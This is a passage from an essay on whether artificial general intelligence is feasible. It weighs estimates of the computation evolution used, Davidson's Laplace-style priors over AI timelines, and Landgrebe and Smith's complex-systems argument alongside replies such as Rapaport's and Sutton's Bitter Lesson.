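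Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, put more weight on the gap between humans and other animals. They conjecture that the two great obstacles in evolution were the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without something that can interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so both have to develop together. Similarly, a new word is useless to the person who coins it until somebody else understands it. They argue that few evolutionary paths lead through such a bottleneck, but do not estimate how few.

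### What luck would mean for builders

If evolution did need enormous luck, the consequences for engineers depend on which steps needed it. Three of the four transitions that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider are the origins of life, eukaryotes and sexual reproduction. Engineers can skip all three because they already have computers and electricity. If those were the hard steps, civilisations would be extremely rare in the universe, but intelligence might still be fairly easy to build.

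Luck in the origin of nervous systems would matter more, because early neurons might contain some trick that engineers have missed. Shulman and Bostrom take this possibility seriously, though they note that computer models already predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well. Luck in the last step to humans would matter most, because that step is closest to what engineers are trying to build. But if that step was language, engineers do not have to invent it, and they can test a program on people who already understand language.

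Engineers can also learn from a lucky result. If a thief guesses the combination of a four-dial lock on the first try, anyone who sees the dials can then open it without luck. Shulman points out that people can study and dissect animal nervous systems. Reading a brain is far harder than reading four dials and may take a very long time, but that difficulty does not depend on how many planets failed to produce a brain. Biological reproduction already copies the design routinely, whenever a child grows a brain from inherited instructions.

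If evolution succeeded by luck, that would be the biggest problem for engineers who plan to repeat its search from the beginning. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10²⁰, they might have to simulate evolution on 10²⁰ planets to get one success. Their search could also get stuck. Shulman and Bostrom describe how an inferior kind of nervous system might evolve early, spread everywhere and prevent a better one from evolving. Researchers could become attached to an unpromising design in much the same way, but they can abandon it and start again more easily than evolution can. If intelligence evolves reliably once life has begun, the engineers would need to simulate only one planet, though even that may take more computation than anyone can obtain.

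## How much computation evolution used and what engineers can skip

The modest pessimist's claim that only a planet has the resources for the search depends on how much computation evolution used. Several researchers have estimated this in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Because natural selection did no arithmetic, they estimate the computation needed to simulate it.

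### Insects and worms

Shulman and Bostrom made their estimate in 2012. They count only the period since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, because engineers can skip the earlier steps. A simulation has to run an animal's brain to find out how good it is, and testing candidates is usually the most expensive part of artificial evolution, so they count neurons:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), they would have 10²⁴ between them. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
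2. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. People hardly affect it, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all.
3. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. Multiplying these figures by the cost of simulating one neuron for one second gives the total.

Nobody knows how much detail the last step requires, and the total depends heavily on it:

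| Model of a neuron | FLOP per neuron per second | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic model | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Detailed model with many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to run at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to finish the computation in one year, though their inputs give about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and they judged that another century of improvement at the usual pace would not close the gap.

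Ajeya Cotra made a simpler estimate in 2020, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that people call Biological Anchors. The report forecasts "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and this is a slightly different target from AGI. One of its reference points, the evolution anchor, is the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra treats the typical animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumes that 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment, each performing 10⁴ FLOP a second. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, this makes

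10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

If any one of these inputs is ten times too high or too low, so is the total, and the true figure would be 10⁴⁰ or 10⁴². The number of worms could easily be wrong by that much, since estimates run from 10²⁰ to 10²². If all three inputs were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the total would be 10³⁸ or 10⁴⁴. Errors carry through to Shulman and Bostrom's totals in the same way, but there the computation assumed per neuron alone can change the total by a factor of 10¹⁰. Cotra's figure works out to about 33 FLOP a second per neuron, since a common laboratory nematode has 302 neurons. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's method would give about 10⁴³.

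Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, try to cap the figure using the energy Earth receives from the Sun. They assume that living things on average turn energy into computation no more efficiently than the human body or brain does, and get upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These limits look too low for the method. The sunlight reaching Earth could power nearly 10¹⁶ brains at 20 watts each. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, as Cotra assumes, they would perform about 10⁴⁷ FLOP in 10¹⁶ seconds. Justifying a lower cap requires assuming that nervous systems received only a tiny share of that energy, which is plausible but needs its own estimate.

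### The largest training runs

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times as large, and even 10³⁸ FLOP would be 200 billion times as large. The true record may well be higher, because developers often don't disclose these numbers. Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute* that estimates for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain. But a record 100 times higher would make little difference to a gap of this size.

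Bigger data centres will not close the gap soon. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's suggested range, the site would need about two trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP.

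The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years, but the energy required makes this very unlikely. A modern AI chip performs roughly a trillion operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in 18,000 years.

So the modest pessimist is right about one method. Rerunning the evolution of nervous systems neuron by neuron would take more computation than anyone can obtain, and no plausible correction to the estimate's inputs changes that.

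Other methods may need less computation than evolution did. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animals together perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 50 seconds. No lineage becomes noticeably more intelligent in that time, but the same amount of computation turned a network of random weights into Grok 4, which can write working programs. Grok 4 is not an AGI, and this figure excludes the computation used to evolve the people whose text it learned from, but engineers do not have to repeat that evolution.

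### A world to evolve in

Sempere thinks the evolution anchor may be far too low. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so simulating their behavior requires simulating the animal's surroundings too. For example, a program that learns Go by playing needs both a simulated player and a simulated board.

The extra computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings depends on how much of a world each animal needs. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP a second. One such world shared by all the animals would add a negligible amount to the 10²⁵ FLOP a second that their brains use. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own Minecraft, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The surroundings would take more computation than the brains if they needed more than 10⁴ FLOP a second per worm, which is very little for a patch of soil with moisture,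 chemicals and bacteria in it.

Sempere does not claim to know how detailed the world would have to be, and suggests only a small change to most people's forecasts. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify this objection but gave up because they made little progress.

Shulman and Bostrom considered the problem in 2012. A simulation accurate down to the last particle would need an infeasible amount of computation. Robots in the real world would not need simulated physics, but they would live only as fast as real animals, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years. However, Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. Natural selection favors fast instincts and sharp eyes, whereas an engineer could build an artificial world that favors abstract reasoning. AI programs at the time were already learning in very abstract worlds,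 such as simple games and symbolic mathematics.

Language models have since made the objection less important. A model that learns to predict text doesn't need a simulated world, because people have already written about their experience of the real one. The objection still applies to skills that people rarely put into words, such as tying a shoelace. To learn these, a machine may need either a good simulation or a lot of practice in the real world.

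### Paying for the wrong things

The estimates could also be far too high, because they include the computation behind everything nervous systems did, and natural selection was not a search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. An animal that will probably be eaten within a week has little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection pressure comes from contests unrelated to thinking, such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing the same lethal mutations.

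An engineer who evolved programs could select for problem-solving directly. Tests of slowly increasing difficulty would give the programs partial credit at every stage, and the engineer could change the method when progress stopped. The tests could also be short. Suppose that a worm lives for 20 days, or about 1.7 million seconds. Simulating a 17-second test instead of the worm's whole life would cut the computation by a factor of about 100,000, if such a test could identify the better worms.

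Engineers can also copy the weights of a trained network in minutes and start the next experiment from there, without repeating the training. An animal's offspring inherit its genes, but they have to grow new brains and learn almost everything again.

Shulman and Bostrom think savings like these could plausibly remove many factors of ten, but say the number might be 5, 10 or 25 for all anyone knows. Applied to Cotra's figure, a saving of 5 factors of ten leaves a search needing as much computation as two billion Grok 4 training runs. A saving of 10 leaves 20,000 such runs, which is out of reach today but may not always be. A saving of 25 leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an ordinary graphics card can do within minutes. This range is so wide that estimates of the computation improved evolution would need give almost no support to either side.

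### Mutations and gradients

Most AI developers do not evolve their networks. They use gradient descent, and a comparison with random mutation shows how much cheaper a search can become when the method changes. Take a network with a billion weights and a loss that measures how badly it performs. For a small change to the weights, of length ε, the loss changes by approximately

ε × |*g*| × cos θ,

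where |*g*| is the steepness of the slope at that point and θ is the angle between the change and the steepest way uphill. The best possible change points straight downhill, where cos θ is −1.

A mutation is a change in a random direction, and testing it gives the new loss, which reveals the slope in that direction only. For a network with a billion weights, calculating the gradient gives the slope for every weight, and together these slopes give the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The calculation takes only about three times as much computation as one test. Measuring the same slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a billion tests.

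Evolution can make progress without knowing every slope, by keeping the mutations that help, but it needs many more steps than gradient descent. In a space with a billion dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the slope. If θ is the angle between a mutation and the slope, the typical size of cos θ is 1/√1,000,000,000, or about 1/31,600. Selection also discards the half of all mutations that go uphill. On average, it takes about 79,000 mutations to achieve as much as one gradient step of the same length.

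That figure applies to an even slope. On a curved one, such as the inside of a bowl, a long sideways step climbs the wall and loses more progress than it makes. Useful mutations therefore also have to be shorter, by a factor of up to about 31,600. The two slowdowns multiply, so mutation can be roughly a billion times slower.

Real evolution improves on this by testing many mutations at once across a population, and sex brings good ones together in the same animal. But a single life gives much less information than a single test of a network, which gives a precise loss. An animal either leaves offspring or does not, often for reasons that have nothing to do with its genes.

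Gradients have limits. A programmer can calculate them only for a score that changes smoothly with the weights, and nobody can write down the slope of an animal's number of grandchildren with respect to one of its genes. Natural selection can also alter the layout of a brain, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the weights of a layout that somebody has already chosen. Gradient descent also cannot reach intelligence if no series of small improvements leads there, so the comparison with evolution counts against the view that the search is too long, but not against the view that no such series exists.

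### What fits into a genome

The information evolution accumulated about building brains had to fit into part of the 750-megabyte human genome. If evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP to produce the genome's 6 billion bits, it used about 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP per bit. At that rate, the computation used in the whole Grok 4 training run would produce about one thirty-thousandth of a bit.

A human brain has at least 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genome cannot list them one by one. It has to work more like a recipe for growing a brain that can then learn. The learning takes relatively little computation. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 18 years, roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Given the right starting point, that is enough to produce an intelligent adult. The dispute is about how much computation it takes to find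 that starting point.

Something short can be very hard to find. A modern encryption key fits into 16 bytes, and guessing one takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ tries on average. If the recipe for a brain were like that, its small size would not make it easy to discover. Optimists sometimes overlook this when they infer that the search must take little computation because the genome holds only 750 megabytes, less than programmers often write. Squark and Hutter had the same possibility in mind when they suggested that intelligence might be the product of a very long computation.

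The comparison with a key fails in one respect. An almost-right key opens nothing, but each ancestor of today's humans had a genome that worked well enough to be passed on. So unless evolution crossed some large gap by luck, a searcher could find the recipe in stages.

Engineers also don't need to keep their recipe short. Evolution had to fit everything into a genome small enough for an animal to copy in every cell, while a developer can train a network with hundreds of billions of weights on text. As with the three-node network, a larger solution can be easier to find than a compact one.

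### Perception and movement

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that the timeline of evolution shows which parts of intelligence are hard. Perception and movement took most of that time to evolve, and reasoning and language appeared very late. He concluded that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once an animal can move around and react to its surroundings.

The six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated are 1% of the 600 million years since the first neurons. If ten million early humans were alive throughout that time, each with a brain that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, their brains performed about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. That is 1/50,000 of Cotra's total. By this estimate, an engineer who already had a machine with an ape's abilities would have only that last part of the computation left to do, but it would still equal about four billion Grok 4 training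 runs.

The time evolution took is an unreliable measure of difficulty, because much of it may have passed before there was enough oxygen or before a rare mutation occurred. AI has also developed abilities in a different order from evolution. Programs now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and nobody first had to give them an animal's control of a body. This supports Brooks's view that reasoning is not the hard part, but counts against the view that it has to rest on perception and movement. A pessimist can still argue that, if the time evolution took does reflect difficulty, the human abilities that are hardest to reproduce may be ones people hardly notice, such as following what is going on in a crowded room.

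### A different method has a different cost

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thinks that all such calculations are useless for predicting AGI. In the essay's imaginary conversation, one speaker calculates that evolution took about 10⁴³ operations and concludes that AGI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that engineers will use computation so differently from evolution that the comparison is uninformative. He says the same reasoning would apply to energy, yet nobody would infer from the human brain's use of about 20 watts that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

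He adds that anyone could have known in advance that the figure was too high. People would rerun evolution if they had no idea how to design a mind, but over time they learn more about how to design one. In 2006 hardly anybody could have predicted that gradient descent would become the main method, but it was reasonable to expect that some method needing less computation than evolution would.

This is a strong objection to treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as the likely amount of computation needed for AGI, though Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in the final forecast. The objection is weaker against Sempere's more cautious use of the figure as an upper bound. If evolution on Earth was not a fluke, and if the estimate allowed for a suitable world, then 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough by at least one method, however differently other methods work. An upper bound doesn't support the pessimist's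 case, which requires a lower bound on the computation needed.

Cotra's forecast put AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that this is too late, mainly because Cotra expected training methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year and they became about three times as efficient. At that rate, the computation needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. This supports Yudkowsky's view that knowledge would reduce the computation needed faster than the forecast allowed. But he expected a fundamentally new approach to overturn the calculation, and so far the gains have come from improving the existing one.

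Even among language models, the amount of computation is an imperfect guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements in method that its rivals had made. If two companies that train similar networks on similar text can get such different results from their computers, the results of natural selection in worms are a very poor basis for estimating how much computation AGI requires.

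## The argument from human failure to design intelligence

People who lack the resources to repeat evolution might hope to design an intelligent machine instead. Pessimists reply that people have already tried. They may mean that people have failed so far, that people lack the necessary understanding, or that people could never gain it. The history of AI research is direct evidence only of failure so far. The two claims about understanding need other support, and they count against AGI only if people cannot build what they do not understand.

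### Dreyfus and the early optimists

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found quick success on simple cases followed by disappointment on harder ones. Researchers regarded the simple cases as first steps towards intelligence. Dreyfus replied that by this reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

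Dreyfus blamed the method of the time, which was to write programs that followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He argued that people mostly do not think that way. A chess master sees at once which part of the board matters, and someone who hears an ambiguous sentence usually notices only the meaning that fits the situation. Dreyfus thought this sense of relevance came from having a body and growing up in a culture. He doubted that anyone could write this sense down as rules, because each rule would need further rules about when to apply it.

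Rule-based programs ran into this kind of trouble, and the Lighthill report was similarly pessimistic in 1973. But chess was a poor example for Dreyfus. The program Mac Hack beat him in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like what Dreyfus said chess masters do. He may have been right about chess masters, but a machine could win without playing the way they do.

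He also aimed his criticism mainly at AI that relied on explicit rules. In the 1980s he and his brother Stuart wrote more hopefully about neural networks, which do not need such rules. They still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs and a human-like body.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Decades of failure are some evidence that a task is impossible, and probability theory can help to measure how much. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies Laplace's answer to AGI. (Davidson's AGI must also do its work for no more money than a person would cost.)

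The calculation treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*. Laplace assumed that before the first trial, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, high values of *p* have become less plausible, and the chance of success on the next trial is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2).

Davidson counts 64 failed years from 1956, when the field began, to 2020. That gives the next year a chance of 1/66. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is

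65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because everything in between cancels. This is about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson does not accept this figure, because Laplace's assumption is far too optimistic about the early years. It implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises to 99%.

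### How much a run of failures shows

Davidson therefore lets the chance of success on the first trial be any number, 1/*N*. Another setting, *v*, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, so that after *n* failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Davidson mostly uses *v* = 1. The chance that *m* more trials all fail is then (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), which gives these results:

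| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year after 64 failures | Chance within 16 years, judged in 1956 | Chance within 16 years, judged after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failure to build AGI so far is strong evidence only against the view that it would probably have been built by now. In the bottom row, 64 years of failure hardly change the estimate, because someone who thought AGI would probably take a thousand years would have expected that. As Davidson points out, anyone who now thinks AGI by 2036 is very unlikely must be relying mainly on an initial belief that it would be very hard to build.

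Davidson prefers a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the best guess, based on comparisons with other projects. For example, 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached took a median of 75 years, and notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. Davidson considers all these comparisons fairly weak. The list of 11 also leaves out projects that never succeeded, which Davidson tries to allow for.

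The same method can measure how much the failures support the claim that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 gave that claim a 10% probability, and thought that if AGI was possible, the chance of success in the first year was 1/300. On those assumptions, 64 failures in a row had a probability of 299/363, or 82%, if AGI is possible, whereas they were certain if it is impossible. The failures therefore raise the probability that AGI is impossible from 10% to only about 12%. For someone who put the first-year chance at 50%, the same failures raise that probability from 10% to 88%. Dreyfus was right that the record should have shaken the early optimists, but it should have much less effect on people who started with lower expectations.

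### Growing effort

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956 and they have far better computers. Suppose instead that each equal unit of effort is a trial, and that total effort so far will double over the next decade. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of success in that decade of

1 − (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1),

which is about 50% for any large *n*. However many attempts have failed, the next decade will contain as many again. A lower first-trial chance reduces this figure, but by less and less as the failures accumulate.

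Davidson measures effort more carefully, by percentage increases in researchers' total work or in the computation behind the largest AI systems. With middling assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each calendar year counts as a trial, 8% if trials are defined by researchers' work and 15% if they are defined by computation. Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 was about 8%, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%.

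A pessimist could also start counting failures earlier, perhaps in 5000 BC, since people have tried to save themselves work since ancient times. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age was a much worse opportunity to build AGI than a year in the 1990s. If Davidson weights years by how fast technology was advancing, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 trials, and the chance is about 3%.

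Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains the model with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, calls the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could be used to estimate that of later trials. Davidson accepts that research is not really a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. In a different model, where AGI requires several steps in order, success is much less likely in the early years, but after a few decades the two models' estimates are within a factor of two of each other.

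A more serious limitation is that the model, by design, leaves out how close researchers are to AGI. A year in which programs learn to hold conversations counts as a failure, just like a year in which nothing happens, because AGI still does not exist. Six more failed years since 2020 lower the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/370. What AI systems learned to do in those six years is much better evidence, in either direction, than the number of years.

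### Minds as complex systems

If people do not understand intelligence well enough to build it, extra effort may be wasted. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the problem is permanent. They published a book-length version of their case in 2022, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate it and answer objections. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a person in a natural and social environment.
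2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts change one another, energy flows in and out, and the range of its possible states is itself unstable. A merely complicated machine, such as a jet engine, may still obey equations that engineers can write down. They say faster computers would not help with complex systems, because people lack a model of such systems for the computers to run.

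Their main technical idea is non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, one history followed for long enough has the same average as many histories at a single moment. They borrow an example of the opposite from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and 1.5 × 0.6 is only 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who began with a dollar have $131 on average, while the typical player has half a cent. (Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are much less regular than this.)

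They connect this to machine learning through the way developers measure error. The average error on *n* examples,

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer *f*(*x*ᵢ) is from the right answer *y*ᵢ, is a good estimate of the error on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life keeps producing situations from a different distribution, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate.

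This shows that a trained model has no guarantee of doing well in new situations, not that it will do badly, and people have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence means. But they are strict materialists, so they must accept that a physical system can cope with a non-ergodic world. That system evolved without a mathematical model. Their conclusion therefore also needs the premise that a machine could acquire the same ability only if someone first had an adequate model.

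### Universal approximation, simulated brains and benchmarks

Optimists sometimes appeal to a theorem that neural networks are universal approximators. Given enough nodes, a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights, covers only a fixed range of inputs, and assumes a stable function for the network to match.

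The point about training is correct, as the three-node network showed, but the one about stability is less convincing. A person's reply to the same question depends on what has happened before, but a function can take that history as part of its input, as a chatbot does when it receives the whole conversation so far. In any case, Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the theorem does not establish that AGI is feasible, which is less than their own thesis requires.

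Another objection relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the principle is true and the brain is such a system, a computer could in theory simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith note that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. But a simulated brain that responded to its environment as well as a person does would be an AGI, whether or not it could predict what happened next.

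Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the models had seen those solutions in training. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that is harder to memorise, leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks are also longer and harder.

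These audits are a good reason to distrust particular scores, but some of the faulty problems rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence in machines without showing that it is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests using constantly renewed material from outside the training data will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text they have not seen. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared six weeks after their paper, which is dated 9 October 2026. No model could have memorised a proof, because nobody had found one before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics obeys strict rules and is not a complex system in their sense. That reply would be consistent with their theory, but it would narrow the prediction to tasks such as long conversations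 and practical work in changing surroundings. Scores on freelance projects, which are closer to such work, have also risen quickly.

### Rapaport's reply

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) replied to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He concentrates on their premise that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software. He distinguishes emulation, which does a task in the same way as the original, perhaps down to the same internal steps, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. A pocket calculator, for instance, simulates a person doing long division without copying anything in the person's head.

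Rapaport argues that AGI needs only simulation. People differ in intelligence, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. If a machine had to copy a brain exactly, he asks, whose would it be? He also doubts that a machine needs perfect predictions. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers have accidents too. An incomplete model may even be an advantage, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act.

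Rapaport also finds two meanings in the claim that people "cannot" model complex systems. It may mean that no known mathematics is adequate, or that no possible mathematics could be. He says that Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but offer evidence only for the weaker one. The stronger claim would need a proof like Turing's, which showed that no program can decide in every case whether another program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith instead cite eminent physicists who thought that a sufficient revolution in mathematics was impossible.

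Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to claiming that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Dreyfus had made fun of researchers for a similar mistake, comparing them to people trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree. Both comparisons suggest that a method can be hopeless even though the goal is reachable, but neither identifies a method that would work. In 2023, Rapaport thought that statistical learning alone would probably not be enough, and that researchers might need to combine it with programs that reason by explicit rules.

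The 2026 restatement puts less weight on copying the brain and does not explicitly state the premise about emulation. Landgrebe and Smith now stress that nobody can obtain a model that stays reliable as the world changes. Rapaport's question still applies, because people manage without perfectly reliable models. But Landgrebe and Smith also say they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required, even with the help of optimisation algorithms.

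### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument for such limits in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that thing. A rat's mind, for example, is closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn thinks people may be closed to consciousness in the same way. They know their experiences through introspection and learn about neurons by looking at brains, but neither method acquaints them with both. He concludes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot grasp it.

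Even if McGinn is right, his argument has little bearing on AGI, which only has to match what people can do. A machine could do that even if nobody could explain how experience arises from matter, and even if the machine had no experience. His argument would be much weaker if extended from consciousness to intelligence, because researchers can observe intelligent behaviour from outside, measure it and compare it with what neurons or programs do. The gap between introspection and perception is therefore less of an obstacle.

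According to a popular saying, usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The idea behind the joke, which also applies to intelligence, is that understanding a thing takes a mind more complex than the thing, and no mind is more complex than itself.

One reading of this is that a brain lacks the storage to understand itself, since it could not memorise a list of all its own connections and have room for anything else. But people rarely understand something by listing its parts. A student can understand how salt dissolves without following every ion. It is also logically possible for a system to contain a complete description of itself, since programmers have written short programs that print their own full text.

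The saying also exaggerates the importance of complexity. In 1986 biologists published a map of the connections between the laboratory nematode's 302 neurons, and they still cannot fully explain the worm's behaviour, although their own brains are hundreds of millions of times larger. So even a simple nervous system can be hard to understand, and it is not obvious that a complicated one must be impossible to understand. The saying may be true, but nobody has proved it.

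### Whether one mind must hold the design

People rarely build complicated things alone, so they might be able to build a mind even if no single person could understand all of it. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and nobody knows how to make them all. The engineers who design the wings need to know how much the engines weigh and how much thrust they produce, but not how to cast a turbine blade. Written records let engineers use the work of people they have never met.

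Dividing the work among many people succeeds when a design has parts that affect one another in limited ways. Landgrebe and Smith would deny that a mind divides like this. They point out that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system, as people discover when a drug disturbs one part of the brain's chemistry. Dreyfus's doubts about rules suggest a similar difficulty, because a sense of relevance affects everything a person does and so is hard to assign to one team. If they are right, adding more people might not be enough.

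The builders may also not need to follow the finished product in detail. Deep Blue's programmers understood how it chose its moves, but they could not have predicted those moves without the machine, and none of them could have beaten it. Similarly, the first proof of the four color theorem used a computer to check more than a thousand cases, and mathematicians who accepted the proof had to trust the program because there were too many cases to check by hand.

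### Building without understanding

Both claims about understanding assume that people can build only what they understand, a premise that pessimists seldom defend. Evolution is a counterexample if a process without a mind can count as a builder. Brewers are a human counterexample, since they used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from 2026, gives the example of steam engines, which worked long before physicists could explain them. The attempt to explain them helped create thermodynamics.

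AI developers work in a similar way. They choose the layout of a network, the data and the measure of error, and then an optimisation procedure finds the weights. The developers understand the training procedure quite well, but they do not know in detail how the finished network works.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI favours this approach. Researchers repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first and was satisfying, but in the long run it held back progress, and general methods that used growing computing power overtook it. Deep search won in chess, and search combined with learning from self-play won in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.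 Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down, and that people should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover them.

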